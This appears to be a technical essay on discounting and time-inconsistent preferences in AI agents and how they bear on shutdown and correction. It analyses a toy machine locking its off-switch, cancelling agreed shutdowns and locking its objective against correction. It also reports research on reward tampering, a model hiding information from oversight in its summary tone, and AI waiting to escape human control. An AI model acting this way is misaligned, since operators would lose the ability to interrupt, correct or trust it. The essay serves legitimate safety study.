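Protection usually brings its benefit gradually, and waiting then forfeits some of it. The machine that could weld a cover over its switch, for example, either did so at once or never planned to, depending on H. If the loss from installing protection shrinks over time, the machine may delay, but usually not for long. Suppose that H = 20, the risk is 1% per step, and fitting a cover, which is instant, loses the machine 10/t units at step t. Each step of waiting exposes the machine to a further loss of about 0.19 units. Waiting saves more than that at first, but by step 8 it no longer does, and the machine fits the cover.

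These examples all involve a naive planner, which expects its later selves to follow its plan. A planner that foresaw its own delays might protect itself from interruption sooner.

### A very short half-life

Some people have proposed short horizons as a safety measure. One informal proposal is to give a prototype AI a very short half-life of utility, so that a result loses half its value with each second or minute of delay. This is geometric discounting with a low γ. Even if an AI that wanted paperclips knew that a ten-minute phone call would lead to control of the world in six months, it would make paperclips in the ordinary way, because anything six months away would be worth almost nothing to it.

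The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter. The proposal's rough estimate multiplies this by a further hundred or so for the advantage of working undisturbed, so taking over the world might be worth 10^30 grams of paperclips, or about 2^100. A delay of 100 half-lives would reduce that to the value of a single gram today. The AI would therefore not attempt a takeover if the fastest possible one took more than 100 half-lives, which is 100 seconds if the half-life is one second and more than three months if it is one day.

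The safe delay grows with the logarithm of the prize, so a prize a billion times larger adds only about 30 half-lives. The delay also depends logarithmically on how much the AI would have to give up to start its plan. The figure of 100 half-lives assumes that this is about a gram of paperclips. If the AI had to give up only a billionth of a gram, the threshold would rise to about 130 half-lives, and if it had to give up nothing, no delay would be long enough, because geometric weights never reach zero.

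An AI might also chase a very small chance of an enormous reward that arrives quickly. For example, it might assign a one-in-a-million probability to some exotic physics that would let it make 10^30 paperclips almost at once. Capping the total reward, perhaps at ten paperclips, would remove much of that incentive.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies a similar idea to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Deceiving people on a large scale takes time. If the deception would benefit the oracle only after its horizon, the oracle has no reason to attempt it and might even reveal the scheme to its operators in return for some immediate benefit. The oracle needs a reliable sense of time, so the paper suggests linking its utility function to an internal process that tracks real time, or adding special hardware that supplies the time. Otherwise, a half-life measured in computing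 steps could last for very different periods on different machines.

### Power that pays for itself

In the 100 half-lives estimate, a takeover is one long project with a payoff at the end. A stronger objection is that an AI could become powerful through a series of short plans, each worth carrying out for its immediate results.

Suppose the lid machine can connect idle presses in neighbouring workshops. At each step it can add 10% to the number it controls, and the new presses start stamping immediately. Even with H = 1, it connects as many as it can, because this produces more lids in the current step. After 50 steps it controls about 117 times as many presses as it started with, though it never planned to control them all or looked more than one step ahead. Its stake in avoiding shutdown has grown by the same factor, because rH rises with the reward per step even when H stays the same.

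Short horizons protect better when the machine has to choose between growth and output. Suppose instead that it can use each press for one step either to stamp a lid or to build a tenth of another press. Building sacrifices one lid now for a tenth of a lid at each later step. A rolling planner with H = 10 only stamps, because building would not make up for the lost lid within its window. Under geometric discounting, building is worthwhile only if γ is above 10/11, a half-life of about 7.3 steps. A short half-life is therefore safer if power takes effort to acquire and grows more slowly than the AI discounts the future.

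A slightly longer rolling horizon combines this objection with the endless-delay example. With H = 12, the machine's best plan is to build presses at the first step and stamp lids later. It makes the same plan at the next step, so it builds again. After 50 steps, it has 117 presses for every one it started with and has not stamped a single lid. A machine with a deadline at step 100 also builds at first, but it switches to stamping for the last 11 steps. The rolling planner is useless to its owner but not harmless, because it would keep acquiring presses until it ran out of steel or space.

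### Training with a short horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short horizon during training prevents a system from learning harmful plans that take several steps. In one experiment, an agent on a grid earns 1 unit for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 units per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, so the agent can earn more by pushing one in front of the camera and then getting both into the hole. The camera works much like an off-switch, so blocking it is a way to avoid interruption.

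The researchers varied how many steps of future reward counted in training. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block and left the camera alone, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

A one-step agent would ordinarily have no incentive to walk towards a block. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval solves this by adding an immediate reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later, so the foresight comes from the overseer. In the grid experiment, the approval came from the values of a policy that did not tamper with the camera. When the researchers made this guidance less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still gave good results without tampering.

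They found the same pattern in a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Training each step separately avoided this, and the resulting programs did better on independent tests.

These results support the view that short horizons remove a reason to prepare for later gains. They don't show that a system trained this way will always consider only the next step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained on one word at a time learn to write coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue goals its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage. The method also doesn't prevent harmful actions that earn reward within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected answers.

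How much a one-step horizon restricts an agent depends on what counts as a step, since a single command might start a program that runs for a week. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the biggest piece of work that people can evaluate accurately. The overseer's approval must also be based on the consequences they expect from an action, not on its real consequences. In an experiment with loan applications, the researchers instead based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, where the fixed copy could use it in the loan decision.

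## Discounting that makes preferences reverse

The abrupt edge of a rolling horizon can make a planner's preferences reverse, and so can weights on future rewards that decline smoothly with delay. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, illustrate this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which in its simplest form gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). These weights fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

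An agent knows on Monday that it will have to choose on Tuesday between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday.

| Day | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

The agent learns nothing overnight, but waiting from Tuesday to Wednesday reduces a reward's value by a third when judged on Monday and by half when judged on Tuesday. People often behave similarly. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

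### When an agent keeps to its plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it. The person in his model divides a fixed stock of goods over a period and knows the future with certainty, so surprises cannot explain a change of plan.

Strotz separates two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that reason is just as strong in March as in August. Or they may care less about September 26 because it is far away, and that reason weakens as the date approaches. The distinction makes no difference in a theory that treats the present date as fixed, so economists had commonly overlooked it.

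Strotz found that if weights depend on distance in time, the person is sure to keep to the plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as in geometric discounting. He called this the "harmony case".

Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to environments that involve chance and to weights that change in any way with the agent's age. They prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its later weights are a rescaling of its first ones.

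One half of the proof is immediate, since rescaling the weights never changes which policy is best. Conversely, if the later weights are not a rescaling of the first ones, then the relative weight of some two dates has changed, and some pair of rewards on those dates will make the agent reverse its preference. In the example above, Wednesday's weight is 2/3 of Tuesday's when seen from Monday and 1/2 of it when seen from Tuesday. Suppose the agent can choose between 1 unit on Wednesday and r units on Tuesday, with r halfway between these ratios, at 7/12. On Monday the agent plans to wait, because r is less than 2/3. On Tuesday it takes the earlier reward, because r is more than 1/2. Any other r between the two ratios also produces a reversal, so if the Wednesday reward is 30 units, any Tuesday offer between 15 and 20 units will do, including Miller and Yampolskiy's 16.

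The theorem also shows why geometric discounting is the only consistent rule based on delay alone. Write w(j) for the weight on a reward j steps away, with w(0) = 1. At step 0, the weight on step t is w(t), and at step 1 it is w(t − 1). Consistency requires a single number α such that

w(t − 1) = α × w(t) for every t from 1 onwards.

So w(1) = 1/α, w(2) = 1/α², and in general w(t) = γ^t, where γ = 1/α.

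| Weights at step k | Time-consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline: 1 if t < m | Yes | The weights on the remaining steps never change |
| Power: t^(−β) | Yes | The weights depend on the date, not the delay |
| Geometric: γ^(t − k) | Yes | Each step multiplies all remaining weights by 1/γ |
| Rolling horizon: 1 if t − k < H | No | The weight on step H is 0 at step 0 and 1 at step 1 |
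| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + t − k) | No | The ratio between neighbouring steps changes |

Inconsistency also undermines the Bellman equation, which assumes that the agent's later choices will be good by its present weights. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential (geometric) discounting as the overlap between two independent properties. One is that the weights for successive periods multiply together, and the other is that they depend only on delay. If discounting has only the second property, the equation fails because the later self will use different weights.

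### Agreeing to a pause in advance

Suppose the lid machine discounts hyperbolically and its operator wants to pause it on Tuesday to fit a better die. Without the pause, the machine would earn 16 units on Tuesday. With it, the machine would earn nothing on Tuesday and an extra 30 units on Wednesday. If the operator asks on Monday, the machine agrees, because it values the extra earnings at 10 units and the lost work at 8. On Tuesday it values the extra earnings at 15 units and the lost work at 16, so it refuses.

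The machine's stake in avoiding the pause has gone from −2 to +1. The change is small, and the machine will allow the pause if resisting would lose it more than 1 unit. The stake can be larger. If Tuesday's work were worth 19 units, on Monday the machine would still agree to the pause, by 10 to 9.5, but by Tuesday its stake in avoiding it would be 4.

If an operator asks such a machine whether it will accept a future pause, the answer may be honest and still not predict what the machine will do. In the original example, if the weights also apply to fractions of a day, the machine's preference changes only about three and a half hours before the pause. Asking further ahead makes the answer less informative. Two neighbouring days in the distant future have almost equal weight, so the machine will agree to nearly any pause that gains it even slightly more than it loses. Strotz noticed that the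 US Army used a similar pattern in recruiting by giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted to join but not right now.

A useful test therefore has to offer the choice when the machine is about to lose something. An operator also needs to distinguish a reversal from a change of mind caused by new information, and can do so by asking about the same pause next week. A machine that refuses today because it has discovered that the new die is faulty should also refuse next week's pause, while one whose discount weights have shifted will agree to it.

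With a rolling horizon, the preference can reverse in the other direction. If pausing at step 3 means the H = 4 machine loses 1 unit but gains 2 units at step 4, it refuses the pause at step 0 and agrees from step 1 onwards, just as it switched to the larger special job in the earlier example. A time-consistent agent gives the same answer whenever it is asked, if it answers honestly and learns nothing relevant in the meantime. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 would agree to the Tuesday pause on both days, and one with γ = 0.5 would refuse on both.

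### Myopia as disagreement between decisions

AI safety researchers often call an agent *myopic* if it fails to look ahead in some way, and one informal proposal uses time inconsistency to make this precise. It starts from a *generalized objective*, which specifies how much weight each reward i should get in each decision n. These numbers work like the discount weights d(n, i), but they need not express impatience and can let the agent pursue different things in different decisions. The objective is myopic if no single list of weights on the rewards could replace the separate lists for each decision, allowing for rescaling.

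Myopia in this sense depends on whether an agent's preferences change over time, and has little to do with how far ahead it looks. An objective that ends in two steps is not myopic, because the agent values outcomes the same way at both decisions. A rolling horizon of a thousand years is myopic, and so is hyperbolic discounting, even though it gives every future date some weight.

Designers may want an agent's preferences to differ from one decision to the next. For example, a system that predicts a series of events should make each prediction as accurate as possible, even if a less accurate one would make later predictions easier. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that imitates a human and cares only about its present step. This agent would never give the human a simple plan just to make it easier to imitate the human carrying it out.

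An agent that counts only the present step fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, but its decisions don't conflict. At each step it gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no objection to what it will choose later. An agent with a two-step horizon or hyperbolic weights does object, so it may have a reason to interfere with its later choices.

Even the one-step agent may cause harm. If publishing a forecast of a bank run would cause the run, a predictor could score well by issuing it, even if its objective covered only that one prediction. Myopia also depends on the agent's successive decisions not being coordinated. The two-step planner described earlier waits forever for a slightly better reward and ends up with nothing. Stopping at step 2 would be better by 2/3 of a unit under both the weights used at step 1 and those used at step 2, and no worse under the weights used at any later step.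 A system that learned to take every such opportunity would behave as if it had one consistent objective, and the designer would lose whatever protection the disagreement between its decisions had provided.

### Simulated agents

Lamont and colleagues compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in simulations where an agent could take 4 units immediately or spend six steps reaching 1,000. The agent knew its environment exactly, so mistaken beliefs could not explain its behaviour. It planned up to ten steps ahead by sampling possible futures. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

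| Weights | Settings | Reported behaviour | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | Takes the 4 up to γ = 0.4, erratic at 0.5, goes for the 1,000 from 0.6 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ × delay) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | Takes the 4 up to κ = 1.8, goes for the 1,000 above that | 200 at κ = 1.8, otherwise 0 |
| Power, t^(−β) | β = 1.01 | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then mixes, then only goes for the 1,000 | 0 |

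The endless delay described earlier occurred at κ = 1.8, where all 200 of the agent's actions departed from the previous plan. The agent with power discounting earned 15,412 units, which works out to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones.

The study illustrates endless delay well but is a poor guide to when it occurs. The types of behaviour match the theory, but the settings at which they appear do not match the published formulas. A larger κ makes the weights fall faster, so it should make the agent less patient, but the simulated agent became more patient. At κ = 1.8, setting off immediately is worth 1,000/10 = 100 units and taking the 4 units first is worth only about 89, so an exact planner would not delay until κ reached about 8. At κ = 10, setting off is worth 19.6 units and taking the 4 units first is worth 20.4, and the same comparison recurs at every step. An exact planner with geometric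 weights would switch at a γ of about 0.36, and one with these power weights would go for the 1,000 from the start. The sampling method or the code may account for the differences.

Power discounting also shows that time consistency doesn't make an agent's future choices safer, even though it makes them easier to predict. The agent's weights fall more and more slowly, so it looks further ahead as it ages, as it always planned to, and it can become harder to interrupt. If the lid machine has β = 2 and earns 1 unit of reward per step, and its weights are rescaled so that the present step counts fully, its stake in avoiding permanent shutdown is about 10.5 units at step 10 and 100.5 at step 100. If resisting reduces its reward by 1.5 units and works one time in ten, the machine starts resisting at step 15 and never stops.

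More recent work studies learning rather than planning in a known environment. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents a time-consistent learning method for general discount weights. The method reached high returns faster than an earlier time-inconsistent method by William Fedus and colleagues, partly because it correctly accounts for how the best action changes over time. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to avoid inconsistency, whether or not it counts as irrational.

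### Whether reversals are irrational

The usual argument that preferences that reverse are irrational is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes Alice, who will have 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she values it at only 0.2.

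| Day | Trade she accepts | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | – | 60 | 60 |
| Monday | Gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| Tuesday | Gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

She accepts each trade willingly and ends up worse off on both days. Ahmed notes that foreseeing this wouldn't help her. If she refused the first trade, she would still accept the second and end up with 70 and 20. By her Monday weights that is worth 86, which is less than the 90 she gets from accepting both trades and ending up with 50 and 50.

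Ahmed uses this result against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that people can reasonably care less about their distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits will connect them to it. These connections fade at different rates. Suppose that half of Alice's connections have a 50% chance of lasting each year and the other half have a 90% chance. On average, 70% survive one year and 53% survive two. The first year of delay reduces a reward's value by 30%, but the second reduces it by only about 24%. Alice forms new short-lived memories all the time, so her discounting is always steepest over the coming year, and her preferences reverse.

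A curve of the same shape need not make preferences reverse if it does not restart. Suppose an agent gives no weight to anything after its own shutdown and thinks its risk of shutdown is equally likely to be 50% or 10% per step. It too gives itself a 70% chance of surviving one step and a 53% chance of surviving two. Surviving the first step is evidence that the risk is low, so it then puts its chance of surviving the next at about 76%. Its original weights implied the same figure (53% divided by 70%), so it keeps to its plan. Observers who saw only its first set of weights might wrongly expect it to change its mind.

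In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender rejects the view that only exponential discounting is rational. He points out that Samuelson, who introduced the model, chose it for convenience, called its assumptions arbitrary and denied that it had any bearing on ethics. According to Callender, the model became a standard of rationality only after Strotz's result suggested that any other kind of discounter could be exploited. He thinks non-exponential discounting is often rational, and that researchers should ask what circumstances make it so before they try to correct it.

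Miller and Yampolskiy defend hyperbolic discounters by treating their successive selves as separate decision makers. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the one it ranks highest, and a hyperbolic discounter can do this at every moment. Two people can want different things without either being irrational, and perhaps the same is true of Monday's self and Tuesday's self. Strotz similarly compared a person's life to a family in which the eldest brother controls the estate each year and then dies, leaving control to the next brother, who has different favourites.

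This defence may excuse circular preferences too, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The standard argument against them also relies on a series of trades that leaves the agent poorer, and if a different self makes each trade, none of those selves has made a mistake. A defender can reply that circular preferences conflict at a single moment, whereas Alice's never do. But a decision takes time to make and carry out, and an agent that treats its later selves as strangers will find it hard to carry out any long plan. Alice can also already predict on Monday that her preference will reverse, so she cannot blame the reversal on bad luck.

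The exploitation argument shows that someone who can offer Alice the right trades can profit at her expense. It is less relevant to an agent that never meets such a trader, or one that can borrow and lend freely. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent with access to a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically, because it can always exchange a payment on one date for a payment on another. For an operator, whether the preferences are rational matters less than how the machine behaves, because one that agrees to a pause on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday is equally difficult to manage either way.

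Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that if an advanced AI's objective emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. This argument has the same weakness as predicting power-seeking by counting goals, since training does not pick discount weights at random and most learning systems use geometric ones. Their advice to choose a consistent objective where possible is still sound.

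Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a conflict between a person's present and future selves, as long as the person takes the conflict into account. An agent that does so has a reason to restrict what its later self can do, and it may also restrict an operator's ability to correct that later self.

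## Binding a later self

A naive planner does not foresee that its preferences will reverse, so it expects its later selves to follow its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who plans to play video games today and clean their room tomorrow, and who makes the same plan the next day. A sophisticated planner knows that tomorrow's self will also want to play, so it might clean half the room today or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

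Those two responses correspond to strategies that Strotz described and that *Variance strikes back* (2025) summarizes. Under *consistent planning*, the agent picks the best of the plans that its later selves will carry out. Under *pre-commitment*, it changes what its later selves can do or what they gain by doing it. This form of self-binding can help or hinder an operator who wants to interrupt the agent.

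### A game between successive selves

Consistent planning amounts to a game in which each time step has its own player. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the player at step k chooses only the action at that step and values the whole sequence of rewards using that step's discount weights.

In their small example, the agent can either take 4 units at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or continue and leave a further choice to its next self. At step 1, it weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the remaining two steps 3 and 1.

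| Course of action | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 now | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take the 3 at once | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait for the 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive planner continues because it expects to get 9. Its next self takes the 3 at once, which is worth only 5 by the weights used at step 1. A sophisticated planner works backwards, sees that the plan worth 9 will fail, and takes the 8. Forcing its next self to wait would secure the 9, so at step 1 it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to do so.

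Working backwards requires a last step, which an endless run doesn't have. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable solution still exists, which they call a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, whatever has happened so far, no self can improve its outcome, judged by its own weights, by changing its one action, given how the later selves will choose. The proof assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the total weight on rewards after a given step approaches zero as that step gets later. They set all rewards after some step to zero, solve that shorter game backwards, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. A subsequence of these solutions converges to a policy that is stable in the endless game.

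There may be several stable solutions. One example is the planner with H = 2 that can stop once, for t/(t + 1) units at step t. The naive version waits forever. For the sophisticated version, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two solutions: stopping at the first odd step or at the first even step. If the agent will stop at even steps, the self at step 1 waits, because 2/3 is better than 1/2. The self at step 2 stops, because it expects not to stop at step 3, and step 4 lies outside its window. The self at step 1 prefers the even-step solution, but the theory does not specify how the selves would settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

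A stable pattern may also be a bad one. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who works late every night because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he rested. Each of his selves responds sensibly to what it expects of the others, and as a result he stays tired. The post's formal example depends on a threat of permanent punishment that later selves might not carry out, and subgame perfection is meant to rule out such threats.

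Foresight can make an agent resist interruption sooner. With H = 2, the naive lid machine puts off locking its off-switch in the vault indefinitely, but a sophisticated one locks it there by step 2.

### How a rolling horizon becomes a deadline

So far the agent could only choose actions. Suppose it can also rewrite its objective. At step k, a rolling planner counts nothing after step k + H − 1. Its next self will also count step k + H, and may sacrifice something inside the present window to gain more there. By the weights at step k, this is pure loss. The present self would like every later self to use the weights

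1 if t < k + H, and 0 otherwise,

with k fixed at the moment of rewriting. That is a fixed deadline at step k + H.

The H = 4 lid machine that switches from the smaller special job to the larger one can gain by binding its later self. By its weights at step 0, the switch loses 1 unit, so the machine benefits from any rewrite that keeps it on the smaller job and loses less than 1 unit.

In general, the value to an agent of rewriting itself is the value of its current plan minus the value of what its later selves would otherwise do, both measured by its present weights. This difference can be zero. For example, a machine that can only run or stand idle will always run, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

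Donald Hobson makes the same point in a comment on Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). He writes that an agent that cares only about the next hour will build a subagent that cares only about the first hour after it is created. He adds that aeons later, the subagent might still be working on time travel and worrying that its clock is wrong.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent judging changes by its present objective will not choose to alter its objective or its discounting. The apparent conflict with the previous result disappears once the weights are specified. A geometric discounter leaves its later selves alone because they already weigh the future as it would like, but a rolling planner's later selves weigh it differently, which gives the planner a reason to bind them.

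With H = 20 and 1 unit of reward per step, a rolling planner would lose 20 units if it were shut down at any step. If it rewrites itself at step 0, that loss falls to 10 units at step 10 and to zero at step 20. It also no longer has a reason to keep its press working beyond step 20.

The argument determines what the machine counts, but only up to step k + H. The self that rewrites the objective gives no weight to anything later, so it has no preference between an objective that ends there and one that then starts a new 20-step window. An operator who expects the machine to be indifferent to shutdown from step 20 onwards would need to check which objective the machine wrote.

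### Frozen discount weights

Miller and Yampolskiy describe the equivalent rewrite for hyperbolic discounting. The original weight on a reward j steps away is 1/(1 + j). After the rewrite it is

1/(1 + j + s),

where s is the number of steps since the rewrite. Adding s to the delay makes the agent measure time from the moment of rewriting, which freezes the relative weights of all future dates. If the weight is instead 1 whenever j is less than H, adding s gives 1 whenever j + s is less than H, which is the fixed deadline again.

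Freezing the weights settles the earlier disagreement over a pause. On Monday, the hyperbolic machine is willing to be paused on Tuesday. If it freezes its weights on Monday, it is still willing on Tuesday.

As a run goes on, freezing makes the rolling planner easier to shut down, because its remaining window shrinks, but makes the hyperbolic machine harder to pause for long periods, because it becomes more patient. *Decoupling Time and Risk* gives the figures for hyperbolic weights anchored to the start of a run, which are frozen by design. One more step of delay halves a reward's value at the first step but leaves 10/11 of it at the tenth. Suppose someone wants to pause a machine with these weights for ten steps, each worth 1 unit. Counting the present step fully, the machine would lose 2.9 units if paused at the first step and 7.2 if paused at the tenth.

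Whether freezing is the right way to resolve such a conflict depends on which self judges it. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, considers a person with a long-term and a short-term source of reward. The short-term reward loses value faster with delay, but it regains its full weight at every step because the person always measures delay from the present. Freezing stops it from regaining that weight. With discount factors of 0.99 for the long-term reward and 0.5 for the short-term one, the short-term reward has only about 0.1% of its original relative weight after ten steps. Armstrong objects that this almost destroys something the person cares about.

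In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replies that freezing seems correct by definition. She argues that an agent designing a new agent will usually do best by its current objective if it gives the new agent that same objective. This correctly predicts what the present self would choose, but it doesn't show that the later selves are mistaken. The result also favours whichever self can first rewrite the agent. For example, a machine with H = 20 that learns at step 500 how to rewrite itself sets its deadline at step 520.

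### Reasons not to rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an AI with inconsistent preferences might leave them as they are, at least for a while:

- It may be unable to change them, perhaps because its developers blocked the ability.
- It may not want to, because its objective penalizes such changes or because it accepts some conflict between its goals.
- It may have other ways to control its later self.
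- It may be waiting until it has escaped human control, so as not to alarm anyone.
- It may have something more urgent to do. In their extreme example, an AI spreading through an expanding universe loses resources permanently with every nanosecond of delay.
- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, since clocks run differently at high speeds and near massive objects.

An agent can also control a later self by reducing its intelligence, its resources or the information it receives. A later self that knows it has been weakened, and knows what its more capable predecessor wanted, may decide that obeying is safest. Miller and Yampolskiy concede that this fails if the later self will face too many situations for the earlier one to foresee, and that a less intelligent self may make bad decisions.

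A rolling planner is less likely to wait before trying to escape human control than an agent that cares about the distant future. If a machine with H = 20 delays the rewrite from step 0 to step 30, its self at step 30 will set the deadline at step 50. That doesn't benefit the self at step 0, which cares only about what happens up to step 20. Concealment benefits a rolling planner only if the wait is short compared with the horizon.

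### Selling a shutdown in advance

Suppose the lid machine has H = 20, earns 1 unit per step and has not rewritten its objective. At step 0, the operator offers it 0.01 units to agree to a permanent shutdown at step 20. The machine counts only steps 0 to 19, so the shutdown doesn't reduce its total, and it accepts. At step 1, its window includes step 20, so the shutdown now reduces its total by 1 unit.

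| Present step | Steps the machine counts | Value of cancelling | Value of cancelling if frozen at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1–20 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10–29 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20–39 | 20 | 0 |

If each attempt to cancel has a one-in-ten chance of working and uses 1.5 units, the machine starts trying at step 16. If each attempt uses 3 units, the machine never tries. A trader could also exploit the machine. At step 10, the machine would pay up to 10 units to be released from the agreement, and then agree to be shut down at step 30 in return for another 0.01 units.

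A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 would require about 7.2 units at step 0 to accept a shutdown it could not cancel. If it could cancel for free, it would accept any amount and plan at step 0 to break the agreement. The rolling planner does not plan at step 0 to break the agreement, so its promise is sincere, but its later selves have just as much reason to break it.

The operator can rely on the promise if the later selves cannot undo it or would lose too much by trying. Either condition is easy to arrange at step 0. The machine will hand over the only key to the shutdown mechanism for a token payment, since it expects to lose nothing by doing so. It will also accept a penalty of 21 units for cancelling, which will deter every self up to step 20 if someone can enforce it.

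The machine may even accept a loss to stop its later self from cancelling. Suppose cancelling always works but takes two steps, during which the machine stamps no lids. From step 3 onwards, cancelling saves more lids inside the window than it loses. Judged from step 0, however, it loses two lids and saves none, so the machine at step 0 would give up as much as 2 units to put the mechanism out of its later self's reach.

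By step 10 the same key is worth 10 units to the machine, so the operator has to ask early.

An operator might instead ask the machine to freeze its objective, and would then need to check that it had. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents might base their behaviour on each other's source code, which would let them make kinds of commitment that people cannot. Similarly, an operator could read the line of code that sets the deadline. This works for the lid machine, whose weights are written down, but is much less useful for a trained neural network, in which no single line specifies the objective.

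### Outside control and locked objectives

A sophisticated agent that wants to bind itself may welcome someone else's control, and would have a reason to ask for it. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies an agent that overvalues immediate outcomes as it moves through a network of tasks. The agent gives up if the remaining effort seems greater than the discounted reward. An outsider, such as a teacher or a system designer, can help it finish by removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts.

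The hyperbolic machine is in that position on Monday. It values Tuesday's pause at 2 units, but it can predict that it will refuse the pause on Tuesday. It would therefore give up almost 2 units to let the operator force the pause, for example by moving the off-switch out of its own reach.

But the machine favors the switch only as a way to enforce its own plan. If it assigns a 10% chance to the operator also using the switch to take away work it values at 30 units, it expects to lose 3 units and would prefer the operator to have no switch. So a machine's cooperation with one agreed interruption is poor evidence that it will accept others.

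Self-binding can also obstruct correction directly. A lock that stops a later self from editing the objective may also stop the operator from doing so. A machine that expects the operator to change its goal therefore has a reason to choose such a lock.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse what happens after an agent gains the ability to rewrite itself. A utility function here is a rule that scores outcomes. They compare three kinds of agent:

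| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its current or future policy | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Resists correction |

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic agent does this and stops caring about chess. An ignorant agent is indifferent, because it assumes it will play the same way afterwards. A realistic agent refuses, because it can tell its later self would play worse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will also choose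 the best actions by the original utility function.

The same foresight makes a realistic agent resist its designers if they got the utility function wrong. It may even modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goals. These agents discount geometrically, so they only have to protect their existing objective. A sophisticated rolling planner changes its objective once and then has the same reason to protect it. If it sets a deadline at step 20 and the operator discovers a mistake at step 5, it still has 15 steps of reward to protect.

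### Agents that ignore changes to their objective

A designer can remove this incentive by making the agent naive about changes to its objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this idea in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake. On other squares, the agent can itself change the reward for rocks or diamonds.

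A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The researchers' alternative scores all future outcomes with the reward function the agent has now. This removes the gain from rewriting the function to give easy rewards, but it makes the agent time-inconsistent, because its later selves may have a different function. They consider two ways to handle that:

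- An agent that takes the inconsistency into account avoids the user, keeps its faulty reward function and collects rocks.
- An agent that ignores it plans as if it will control all its later actions and still have its present reward function. It neither avoids the user nor touches the other squares. It passes the user in the course of its work, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The lid machine shows why ignoring the change works. Suppose H = 20 and the operator will replace the lid objective with one for boxes at step 10. At step 0, a machine that accounts for the effect of this change predicts that it will stamp 10 lids instead of 20, so it has a stake of 10 in preventing the change. A machine that ignores the effect wrongly predicts 20 lids either way, and this error makes it easy to correct because it has no stake in preventing the change. If it also ignores changes to its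 discount weights, it has no reason to freeze them either.

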